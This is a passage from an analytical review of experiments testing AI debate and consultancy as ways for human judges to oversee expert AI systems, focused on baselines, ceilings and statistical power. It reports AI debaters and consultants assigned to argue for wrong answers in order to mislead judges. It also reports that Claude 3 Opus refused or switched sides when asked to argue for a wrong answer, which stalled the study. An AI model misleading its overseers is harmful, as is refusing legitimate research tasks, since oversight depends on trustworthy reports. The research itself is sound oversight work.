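For a debate, researchers drop two of the three wrong options. This raises the chance level to 50%, and which wrong option they keep also affects the baseline.

On a hypothetical four-option question, 30% of people who haven't read the story pick the right answer, 45% pick one tempting wrong option, and 15% and 10% pick the other two. If the question is cut to the right answer and one wrong option, and people split between them in the same proportions, 40% will be right when the wrong option is the tempting one, and 67% or 75% when it is one of the other two. A researcher who keeps the tempting option therefore gets a baseline of 40%, while one who picks a wrong option at random gets about 61% on average.

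Michael et al. and Khan et al. kept the best distractor. Kenton et al. generally picked a random wrong option when they converted multiple-choice datasets, such as the exam questions in MMLU. Their QuALITY results aren't affected, because they reused 400 of Khan et al.'s questions. On their other multiple-choice tasks, the random choice probably left debate less room to improve judge accuracy than the best distractor would have.

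Khan and colleagues also chose the best distractor because language models, which are trained to be honest, often conceded when they had to defend an implausible answer. A concession reveals the right answer to the judge, which inflates accuracy with debate. The best distractor is easier to defend because a long story usually contains quotes that seem to support it. Using it therefore lowers accuracy both with and without debate, so it could increase or decrease the gain from debate.

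The distractor also may not tempt the judge as much as its name suggests. The raters had read the story, and an option can tempt them because it resembles a part of the plot that an unaided judge doesn't know. The raters also didn't agree much, with an alpha of 0.21.

### The baselines that resulted

Michael and colleagues asked judges for their confidence before the debaters spoke. It was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. By this measure the filters worked almost perfectly. But in Khan and colleagues' study, people who saw only the question and two options were right 60% of the time, while unaided models scored 48%.

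The two human results don't quite fit together. If the initial confidence that Michael and colleagues recorded matched how often judges were right, judges could be right at most 57% of the time, even assuming every judge was at the far end of each range. One explanation is that judges had hunches they didn't report. Only their final confidence counted towards the score, so they had little reason to think hard about their initial confidence.

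The questions also contain clues to the answers. Pang and colleagues trained models to answer from the question and options alone, and the best scored 38.2% on the hard half, where guessing would score 25%. Under the guessing model, that is equivalent to about 59% with two options. These models were trained on thousands of questions from the same dataset, and Khan and colleagues' judges were not, but people might notice some of the same patterns.

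Chance could also explain the 60%, which comes from 480 judgments on only 24 questions. If the judgments were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points. But if unaided accuracy varies across questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin is about 11 points, and the true baseline could be anywhere from 49% to 71%.

The 24 questions also differed from the 47 in the main human experiment. People remember stories, so Khan and colleagues used new questions each time, and they warn that batches may vary in difficulty. This makes the comparison between the unaided baseline and debate less certain, although a baseline of 71% would still be well below the 88% judges reached with debate.

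The stories are in the public domain and may have been in the models' training data. If the models had remembered the plots, they should have beaten chance without seeing the text, so their 48% suggests that they didn't remember them.

### Upper references and faulty labels

Michael and colleagues estimated their upper reference from the debaters' ratings of the official answer, given after each debate on a scale from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). The debaters gave a 3, meaning the question was completely arguable, 10% of the time. They gave a 2 in 1% of cases and a 1 in 2%.

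If w is the share of questions with a wrong official answer and a is the share that are toss-ups, then

ceiling = 1 − w − a/2.

With w at 3% and a at 10%, the ceiling is 92%. Michael and colleagues report about 92.5%, and rounding in the published shares probably explains the difference.

Better debating can't raise this ceiling. When the official answer is wrong, a judge whom the debate leads to the truth is marked wrong. Even a judge who understands the text perfectly will be right only half the time on questions where it supports both answers equally.

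One way around this limit is to guess which answer the question writer intended. Michael and colleagues told judges to pick the answer that the writer had marked as correct. They concede that the true upper bound may be higher because debaters might also have guessed the intended answer, even where they thought it was wrong. If judges always guessed the writer's intention correctly on the toss-ups, the ceiling would be 97%.

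The judges' errors also suggest that 92.5% is too low. Judges reached the wrong verdict in about 24 of the 154 debates between people. If the debaters' ratings were accurate, doubtful questions should have caused about 12 of those errors, but Michael and colleagues attributed only about three to a bad question. About three more involved fine differences in meaning or an answer that the story only implied. The numbers are small, and the researchers classified the errors themselves, but these counts suggest a ceiling of perhaps 96%.

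The 89% that Khan and colleagues borrowed from Pang and colleagues is the accuracy of actual readers, who had four options to choose from. Accuracy should be higher with only two options and with the stricter filters. However, the 89% is based on the majority answer of three readers, which will usually be more accurate than one reader's answer. The published percentages imply that only about 165 of the 367 questions in the sample were hard, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 92.5% with the whole story, which matches Michael and colleagues' estimate only by coincidence.

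Other researchers have found errors in these labels. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of how well models handle long texts, drew 202 questions from QuALITY and corrected or deleted those with annotation errors. The problem may be worse in datasets with less checking. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates in which their strongest judge model was wrong about a question from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the debater for the wrong answer exploited this. They also examined 12 such debates on computer-generated logic problems, where the correct answer follows from the rules, and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11.

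### Questions chosen because someone missed them

When researchers choose questions that people got wrong, new people will usually do better on them without any help, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a timed reader has a 30% chance of answering correctly on half of the candidate questions and a 60% chance on the other half. A researcher gives each question to five readers and keeps it if at most two answer correctly. Those readers will average 26% on the questions kept, but new readers would average 38%, because some questions passed only through the first readers' bad luck.

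A researcher who used the 26% as a baseline would attribute to debate 12 points that it hadn't produced. Measuring the baseline again with new judges after choosing the questions, as Khan and colleagues did, avoids this error. The filter also sets the ceiling too high. Untimed readers scored 100% on the filtered questions because the filter kept only questions they had answered correctly, and new readers would score lower.

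Selecting missed questions can also raise the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose 5% of the official answers in an exam are wrong, and a model gets 80% of the other questions right but never agrees with a wrong official answer. Among the questions it appears to miss, 21% have a wrong official answer.

One medical dataset shows how serious this could be. It is one of five in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), a collection for testing methods of supervising AI. It contains 319 five-option exam questions, chosen so that a version of GPT-4 had answered 20% correctly, which is exactly chance. Two clinicians then answered each question with internet access, taking a median of 29 minutes per question. Neither reached the official answer on 97 of the 319.

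Some of these questions may be very hard, and others may reflect differences between British and American medical practice. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell which had wrong answers, so they marked all 97 as unreliable and reported results only for the other 222. This precaution is reasonable, but it also removes some of the hardest valid questions.

For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did poorly on the set. This affected at least one clinician, who had answered every question. That clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians showed no significant change. Debate judges who know that researchers picked questions people tend to miss could likewise avoid the obvious answer, which would raise the unaided baseline.

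### Sensitivity against representativeness

A question can't help measure the difference between two conditions if judges always get it right, or always get it wrong, in both. Suppose that, with or without debate, judges always get 40 of 100 questions right and another 20 wrong. On the remaining 40, debate raises accuracy from 50% to 75%. Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, and a study that draws questions at random for each condition needs 354 judgments per group to detect the gain. A study that used only questions like those remaining 40 would need 55 per group.

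Using the same questions in both conditions and comparing the results question by question reduces the 354 judgments to 138, but 83 of those are still on questions that can't show a difference. Deleting these questions after seeing the results would raise the gain from 10 points to 25 without adding any evidence.

Filtering in advance makes a study more sensitive, but the result applies only to the kind of question that passes the filter. The easy questions that filtering removes are the ones on which debate could do harm, by talking judges out of correct answers. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 25 points on hard questions and lowers it by 5 points on easy ones. If 20% of the questions in actual use are hard, the overall gain is 1 point, whereas a study limited to hard questions would report a gain of 25 points.

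Filters also remove ambiguity, which people who use AI systems can't avoid. Michael and colleagues point out that a real user's question may be unclear, and that the right answer may depend on why the user is asking. An experiment that keeps only questions with one agreed answer can't test how debate handles such questions. Separately, Kenton and colleagues suggest that QuALITY may not test whether it helps when debaters point out each other's mistakes, which is central to the case for debate. They note that Khan and colleagues' model judges were no more accurate after extra rounds of debate.

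The strict filters seem worth their drawbacks for a first test of whether debate can help at all, since a null result on easy or faulty questions would be almost impossible to interpret. Estimating how much debate would help in practice requires a broader sample. Another dataset from Recchia and colleagues is a useful model. It has 113 two-choice questions in law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Reviewers raised concerns about the answers to 20 of these questions, which Recchia and colleagues labelled as inferior rather than deleting, so that other researchers can report results with and without them.

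## Experiments with human judges who cannot read the source text

Four studies from 2022 to 2024 provide most of the early evidence on how debate affects human judges who haven't read the source text. All four used two-option questions from QuALITY. In the two 2022 studies, arguments did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In the two later studies, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

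The author calculated all intervals in this section at the 95% level. They treat every judgment as independent, except where the text allows for repeated questions or judges.

### Two null results with judges who could skim

In the 2022 studies, judges could see the story but had little time to read it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with one to three snippets, short passages copied from the story. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds per question with the whole story on screen. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with both sides' snippets, or with both snippets and arguments.

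Parrish and colleagues chose each wrong option because it had fooled hurried readers, because careful readers had rated it the best distractor, or both. They report judge accuracy separately for each group of questions.

| What the judge saw | Fooled hurried readers only | Best distractor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and snippets | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
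| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

About half of the questions belong in the last column, so overall, snippets raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 8 points, and adding arguments lowered it by 2 or 3.

A floor effect can't explain why the arguments didn't measurably help, because even judges with only the story scored well above 50%. A ceiling effect is also a poor explanation. Judges with snippets scored about 73%, and people with unlimited reading time would probably score 90% to 95% on such questions, so the arguments had room to improve accuracy by 17 to 22 points. The experiment also detected the benefit of the snippets, so it would have detected a similar benefit from the arguments.

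The sample was also large, with three people judging each question in each condition, or about 4,400 judgments per condition for the 1,472 questions in the public data. The margin of error on a difference between conditions is therefore about 2 points, or 3 if repeated judgments of the same question double the variance, so the arguments can have helped very little, if at all.

The arguments influenced judges' choices but did not steer them towards the correct answers. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, even though arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long on average. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, at least after a while. Those who said they read them were no more accurate than those who didn't.

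Parrish and colleagues suggest that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the other side's case. They also consider the time limit as a possible cause, but pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals in their next experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Ten writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The researchers kept the more accurate half of 32 pilot judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment, again with the story on screen. Every judge had snippets, so the experiment compared snippets alone with snippets plus arguments. Judges answered once after the opening round and again after the rebuttals. They could also abstain, which the bonus scheme made worthwhile if they were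 less than 60% sure.

Without arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time in both rounds. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time after the openings and 72.2% after the rebuttals. They abstained on 7% or 8% of questions in each case. If we count each abstention as half right, the average result of a coin flip, accuracy was about 79% without arguments and 76% with them.

More time and better judges had raised accuracy in the comparison condition by several points, leaving perhaps 11 to 16 points of room for improvement. That makes a ceiling effect somewhat more plausible than in the single-turn study. But a ceiling effect would make a gain smaller, and accuracy instead fell slightly.

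This null result is less precise than the earlier one. The degrees of freedom in the significance tests imply that the tests included only 13 judges. If the effect of arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin of error would be about 5 points. The experiment with rebuttals could then have missed a gain of about 2 points, but would probably not have missed one of 10.

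Careless writing is also an unlikely explanation. Members of the research team rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and the averages were all above 7 out of 10. About nine in ten counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they targeted. However, the raters were judging whether they could think of a better argument within the limits of the task, so an argument could score well and still tell the judge very little.

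The most likely explanation for both null results is that the comparison condition already contained the most useful part of a debate. Judges had quotes picked by both sides and could look at the story around them, so the written arguments could add little. Later evidence fits this explanation. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotes. In a separate test, a model judge was much more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together.

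Michael and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Parrish's, offer a similar explanation. They suspect that judges who can skim a story pay little attention to what debaters say about it. They also point out that the 2022 judges couldn't ask questions, and that a debater who knows the exchange will stop after one rebuttal has less reason to avoid lying.

Debate length alone seems a weaker explanation. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge was equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, though it was a model and neither format was long.

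### Human debaters against human consultants

Michael and colleagues changed most of these conditions at once by hiding the story from judges and letting them question the debaters until they were ready to decide. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes. A consultant got twice as much space, so that judges could receive the same amount of text per round in debate and consultancy.

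Michael and colleagues also changed the comparison. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments add anything to quotes, while theirs tested whether two opposed experts are better than one who may be lying. Since nobody in their study judged from quotes alone, their positive result doesn't contradict the earlier null results.

| Condition | Judgments | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
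| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human experts, judge accuracy was 10 points higher in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04), with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 21 points. The interval touches zero even though p is below 0.05 because the test and the interval use slightly different estimates of random error. The data are about as compatible with a trivial benefit as with one of 20 points.

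Debate recovered a little over half of the 18.5 points of headroom between consultancy and the upper reference of 92.5%. If the true limit is 97%, it recovered about 45% of the headroom. Both figures are very rough, because the interval on the gain runs from none of the headroom to more than all of it.

A study of this size would detect a true gain of 10 points only about half the time, so the observed lead may well be an overestimate.

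The judgments weren't fully independent, because nineteen people took turns as judges and debaters, and each story was used in about three human debates on average. Michael and colleagues checked whether verdicts on the same story or question were more alike than verdicts in general. They mostly found that they weren't, but with so few verdicts per story, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. When they fitted a model that allows for differences in skill between judges, the advantage of debate remained just significant (p = 0.0487).

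Timing is a harder problem, because data collection began in February 2023 but the team introduced consultancy only in June. By the time regular feedback sessions began, participants had plenty of practice at judging human debates but were still learning to judge consultancies. This could have exaggerated debate's lead. But the debate results also include the judges' earliest and presumably least skilled attempts, which would have reduced it.

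Debate also saved judges time, which accuracy does not measure. Judges could choose when to stop, and they ended debates after fewer rounds than consultancies, having seen less of the story (3.5%, compared with 5.8%). If they had been forced to stop consultancies equally early, accuracy in consultancies would probably have been lower and the gap wider.

The 84% accuracy doesn't look like a hard limit. The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged, although a perfect record is less surprising when the best judges are picked afterwards. Many of the mistakes seem avoidable. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. A quarter of these debates ended after a single round, before either debater could rebut the other. A debate could have more than one of these faults.

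### A null result with AI debaters

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judge accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. Michael and colleagues report no difference between the two. The interval for debate's advantage runs from about −15 to +10 percentage points.

With an upper reference of 92.5%, debate could have beaten consultancy by at most 12.5 points. The interval includes most of that range, so the result rules out little beyond a near-perfect debate protocol. If debate had raised accuracy from 80% to 90%, this experiment would have had about a 43% chance of detecting the gain. Reliably detecting a gain from 80% to 85% would have required about 900 judgments per condition. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, by contrast, a similar-looking null result ruled out nearly any benefit.

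The researchers attribute this result to GPT-4 being bad at debating, and they have good evidence for it. The AI debaters together supplied an average of 127 characters of new quotes per round, compared with 362 for the human debaters. About 35% of the text the AI debaters quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for the human debaters. Judges also rated the AI debaters lower for engaging with the other side's arguments, giving them 1.6 out of 5 and the human debaters 2.5.

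GPT-4's weakness partly explains the lack of headroom. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so unconvincing when it argued for a wrong answer that judges were right 87% of the time, compared with only 74% when it argued for the right one. This helped raise judge accuracy in consultancy from 74% with human consultants to 80% with GPT-4, which cut the headroom for debate by a third. A better AI system might have produced more informative debates and also left debate more room to improve on consultancy.

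Michael and colleagues argue that debate gets better, and consultancy worse, as the experts become more skilled. The accuracy figures are consistent with this but can't establish it. Debate's lead over consultancy was about 13 points larger with human experts than with AI experts, but the interval for that difference runs from −4 to +29. Finding a significant lead with one type of expert and not the other doesn't show that the lead differs between them.

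### 953 judgments on 47 questions

Khan and colleagues collected far more data. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The researchers trained 30 people and kept 21 as judges, based on how well they agreed with one another and how good their explanations were. In the final test, judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies.

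Each protocol had a static and an interactive form. In static debate, judges read a finished transcript, while in interactive debate they could comment or ask questions between rounds. Debate beat consultancy in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) forms.

The test produced 953 judgments, about half of them on debates. If all the judgments were independent, the interval around debate's 10-point lead would be about 5 to 15 points. But they cover only 47 questions, with about 20 judgments per question, and each of the 21 judges made about 45.

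Verdicts on the same question tend to go together. If the honest debater picks a useless quote in a static debate, everyone who reads that transcript has the same handicap. Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same question. With n judgments in total and m on each question,

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Judges made about 480 judgments after reading debates, or ten per question. These give as much information as about 250 independent judgments if ρ is 0.1, and about 170 if ρ is 0.2. Adding judges wouldn't help much, because with 47 questions and a ρ of 0.2, even an unlimited number of judges would give only as much information as 47/0.2 = 235 independent judgments.

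This formula applies to the accuracy of debate alone. Differences between questions and between judges add less uncertainty to the comparison with consultancy, because both conditions used the same questions and judges. A hard question lowers accuracy in both, so much of its effect cancels. Variation in how much debate helps does not cancel. If the benefit varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval widens to about 3 to 17 points. If it also varies across judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval becomes about 2 to 18 points.

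Debate's overall lead therefore holds under a fairly pessimistic allowance for repetition, but the interactive result alone might not. If the test that produced its p-value of 0.048 treated the judgments as independent, accounting for even slight clustering would raise the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The best reassurance about the choice of questions comes from seven smaller experiments that the team ran before the final test, with the same judges but new questions each time. Accuracy with static debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all the batches, including the final one. Debate also beat consultancy in all seven batches that included both, counting the final test. If the protocols were equally good, debate would win all seven less than 1% of the time. A lucky set of 47 questions can't explain all these results, although the batches aren't exact replications because the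 team changed the prompts, models and word limits between them.

Debate's 28-point lead over the unaided baseline is larger but less certain, because the baseline was measured on different questions. The margin of error is about 12 points after allowing for variation between questions in both sets.

### Whether 88% was a ceiling

In the final test, Khan and colleagues collected between four and eight verdicts on each question under each protocol. When they added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, accuracy with debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

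This shows that most of the remaining errors were specific to individual judges. If 12% of the questions had been faulty or had misled every judge, combining verdicts would have left accuracy at about 88%. If each judge had an independent 12% chance of error on every question, a majority of five would be right 98.6% of the time. The observed figures are close to that, which suggests that verdicts on the same question weren't very strongly correlated. Khan and colleagues do not determine how much of the improvement came from cancelling judges' mistakes and how much from cancelling debaters' mistakes.

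The practical limit for these 47 questions was therefore well above 88%. On a set this small, 98% accuracy means one wrong answer, so the limit for similar questions could be lower. If it is about 97%, debate could have improved on consultancy by 19 points and achieved roughly half of that improvement. Using the borrowed upper reference of 89% instead would put the share at about 90%.

This matters for one of the study's more surprising results. Judges were exactly as accurate in static debates as in interactive ones, where they could ask about whatever confused them. Khan and colleagues conclude that interaction doesn't improve accuracy.

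With about 240 judgments in each form of debate, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so interaction could have raised accuracy from 88% to nearly 94% without the study reliably detecting it. That would be an improvement of about 0.38 on the d scale of signal detection theory. If accuracy had been near 60% in both forms, the margin would have been wider in points, at about 9, but only 0.24 on the d scale. The high starting accuracy therefore made the comparison less sensitive to what judges learned, even though they hadn't reached the ceiling.

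The debaters may be just as much of an obstacle. Khan and colleagues read every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 67% of them the honest debater had chosen its quotes poorly. Often the debater never used a line from the story that would have settled the question. A judge who hasn't read the story can't ask for a line they don't know exists. Judges could also step in only between rounds, so only twice in a three-round debate.

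A further experiment with weaker AI models as debaters supports this explanation. Judge accuracy was lower than in any GPT-4 batch. Part of the drop may have occurred because the questions were new and possibly harder, but the result suggests that accuracy depended on the debaters' skill and might have risen further with better ones.

Both explanations could be true. Debaters who miss the best evidence would limit how much interaction can improve accuracy, and a 6-point margin would hide much of any improvement. More judgments on the same transcripts would address only the margin. A comparison with stronger debaters on several hundred new questions would test both explanations, provided the questions were hard enough to keep accuracy with static debate well below 88%.

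## Experiments with human judges who hold prior beliefs or lack the needed skill

Most judges have an accuracy near 50% before a debate when researchers hide the story from them. Researchers have less control over this starting accuracy when judges instead lack a skill or hold prior beliefs. Three teams have run experiments with human judges of these kinds. One didn't measure starting accuracy, another found it was slightly above 60%, and the third found it was as low as 20% for some judges.

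Unless a study is named as the source, the 95% intervals, p-values and counts of changed answers below are this report's own calculations, which treat judgments as independent.

### Non-programmers judging code

A team at New York University wanted judges to face experts who understood something the judges didn't, rather than experts who had a document the judges couldn't see. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how the team asked five people with no programming experience what short pieces of code would return. Each question showed a function, an input and two possible outputs, one correct and one that GPT-4 had invented to look plausible. Judges could question the AI debaters or consultant and use a search engine.

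The team ran two pilots with four questions each. The easier one used problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the debaters and the consultant. The harder one used problems from another test, APPS, with Claude 3 Opus.

| Pilot | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder problems | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

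A ceiling effect is a better explanation than a floor effect for why debate failed to beat consultancy. Consultancy was at 100% in the easier pilot, so debate could at best have tied. In the harder pilot, even ten correct verdicts out of ten wouldn't have been significantly better than nine. A floor effect can't explain the result, because judges did much better than chance in both debate and consultancy. Someone flipping a coin would get 16 or more of 20 debates right less than 1% of the time.

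Consultancy's lead isn't evidence against debate either. Across both pilots, judges were right 19 times out of 20 after consultancy and 16 times out of 20 after debate, and a difference that large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.34). In the easier pilot, both wrong verdicts after debates were about the same function, and they lowered debate's accuracy by 20 percentage points. The function as printed returns 222 when given the number 8 and a base of 3. But 8 written in base 3 is 22, so anyone who guessed the function's purpose without tracing its steps would pick the wrong output.

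The team didn't report how accurate the judges were without help, so we can't tell how much either protocol helped. Unaided accuracy may have been well above 50%, since several of the functions could be worked out with patience and arithmetic. One judge described working through the computation step by step and reaching one of the two answers without help.

The 90% for consultancy in the harder pilot is also less impressive than it looks. Judges put an average of 65.6% on the right answer when the consultant was honest, 87.5% when the consultant was dishonest and 70% overall. These averages imply that eight of the ten consultants were honest, so a judge who believed every consultant would have scored 80% instead of the 50% the design intended.

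The team blamed the result on the AI systems being bad at lying. GPT-4 Turbo argued vaguely, and one consultant defended a wrong answer by appealing to the code's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic. Another debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for a wrong answer if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone. Even without such a hint, it often refused or switched sides on easy questions. It refused less often on harder questions, but the honest debaters also made more mistakes on them. Judges rarely used the search engine, and some searched only for a variable name.

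The team included consultancy partly to check that the AI systems could fool a non-expert. The systems almost never did, so the team concluded that the setting was invalid and dropped the project in that form, without counting it as a negative result for debate. That seems right, because a judge who can spot a lie without help doesn't need an opponent to expose it.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

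In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges for their beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges decided whether factual claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They answered before and after three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters. The AI systems could cite reliable and unreliable sources, which the judges couldn't look up.

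Each protocol produced 448 sessions. The last two columns give the share of initially wrong answers that judges corrected and the share of initially right answers that they gave up.

| Judges and protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 42% | 36% |
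| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 49% | 25% |

Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while for sceptics the difference was 4.7 points. Different starting points can't have produced this contrast, because every group started between 59% and 65%, well away from both chance and the top of the scale. The contrast is slightly larger if we compare changes in accuracy instead of final accuracy, at 14.4 points against 2.0. Random answering doesn't explain it either, since it would have lowered both groups' accuracy in consultancy, and the sceptics' accuracy rose.

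Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The groups differed in consultancy, where mainstream judges abandoned more than a third of their right answers. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges agreed with it 71% of the time and sceptics 53% of the time. When the consultant was right, the figures were much closer, at 86% and 82%. Perhaps people who distrust official advice are also harder for an AI adviser to mislead. The large advantage of debate for mainstream judges mostly reflects how badly they did without an opposing debater.

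The contrast could also be due to chance. The difference between 15.2 and 4.7 points has an interval from about −2 to 23 points. Rahman and colleagues also found no significant interaction between belief and protocol (p = 0.13) in a model that accounted for repeated sessions by the same judge.

The order of the experiment is a bigger concern for debate's overall lead of 10 points over consultancy (70.1% against 60.0%). All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. These judges didn't know much more about the claims, since their accuracy was 63.2% before the debates, compared with 61.4% before the consultancies. But they had more practice and were probably better at weighing arguments. The selection matters less for the rise from 63.2% to 70.1%, which compares the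 same judges before and after the debate.

An early version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested claims about climate change only with AI judges. The version presented at NeurIPS 2025 adds human judges for these claims and reports a lead for debate of 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate change. Since the lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, the lead on climate change was presumably about 4. Reliably detecting a 4-point lead at similar accuracy would take more than 2,000 judgments per protocol.

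### A start below chance

The sceptics in that study began above 50% despite their beliefs. Carro and colleagues wrote questions on which a false belief would lead people to the wrong answer. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. They asked each participant about the topic first, and then about the specific pair of statements.

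The study had 507 participants, recruited online through Prolific. Each judged only one debate or consultancy, and this between-subjects design avoids the repeated judgments that complicate earlier studies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 judges who read a debate (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 judges in consultancy.

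Judges' accuracy rose 16.3 points with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Random answering alone would raise it to 50%, which accounts for 8.7 of those points. The other 7.6 could be due to chance, because 53 of the 92 judges were correct and the confidence interval, about 47% to 68%, includes 50%. Debate also isn't clearly better than consultancy in final accuracy, since the difference is 8.9 points with an interval from −6 to 24.

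The debate group was also 10 points less accurate before anyone had read an argument. About 2 of those points arose because more of its members held the false general belief (49%, compared with 40% in consultancy). Carro and colleagues had randomly removed some responses to balance the groups, but the consultancy group remained uneven. Most of the rest arose because judges with the false belief were initially right only 20% of the time in the debate group, compared with 37.5% in consultancy. Chance could easily produce a gap that large in groups of 45 and 32 people. Debate judges also earned more on average (£16.93 an hour, compared with £11.48 in consultancy), which might have affected who took part or how hard they tried.

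Comparing the changes in each group's score allows for their different starting scores. By this measure, debate leads by 18.8 points, with an interval from about 2 to 36. But this probably overcorrects, because if unlucky guesses lowered the debate group's first score, some of its rise would have happened without a debate. The most plausible estimate of debate's lead is between 8.9 and 18.8 points.

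### Whether judges moved towards the truth

The same people answered before and after the debate, correcting 19 of 54 wrong answers (35%) and abandoning 4 of 38 right ones (11%). A gap that large would be rare if they had answered at random (p = 0.008), although a correction for multiple tests like the one Carro and colleagues used would raise the p-value above 0.05.

If random answering caused all four losses, it should also have corrected about six of the wrong answers. That would explain only about 2 points of the 16-point gain, much less than the 8.7 points it could explain in principle. This estimate is rough because it rests on four people.

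Two other groups in the study also answered before and after reading a debate. They then discussed it, either with other people or with two AI models, and answered a third time. Their second answers came before any discussion, so they can be combined with those of the main debate group.

| Group | Judges | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
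| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 of 61 (34%) | 7 of 66 (11%) |
| Debate, later discussed with AI | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 of 52 (35%) | 14 of 53 (26%) |
| All debate groups above | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |

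Together, the 324 judges started almost exactly at chance, so random answering could explain at most 1.5 points of their gain. After the debate, their accuracy was clearly above chance (interval 53% to 64%), a gain of about 10 points (interval 5 to 16). The headline gain of 16 points is probably too high because it comes from the group that started lowest, and regression to the mean would raise that group's accuracy.

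More judges switched answers in consultancy than in debate. Over 40% of consultancy judges did so, but switches to right answers and switches to wrong ones nearly cancelled out. The same pattern would appear if judges answered at random, or if they tended to follow the consultant whether or not the consultant was right. Judges corrected wrong answers at about the same rate in both protocols. Debate did better because fewer judges abandoned right answers, as in the COVID-19 experiment.

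Even when the debate groups are pooled, their final accuracy is not clearly higher than consultancy's. The difference is 9.9 points, with an interval from −2 to 22. The interval is wide because there are only 80 consultancy judges, so adding debate judges would barely narrow it.

Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as in the main debate group. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak, since the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points. These judges' first and second questions also differed, so a change from wrong to right doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

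### Results by initial belief

Across all five conditions, the 223 people who held a false general belief were right about the specific statements 30% of the time (interval 24% to 36%) before they read any arguments. Judges like these can therefore start with an accuracy below 50%.

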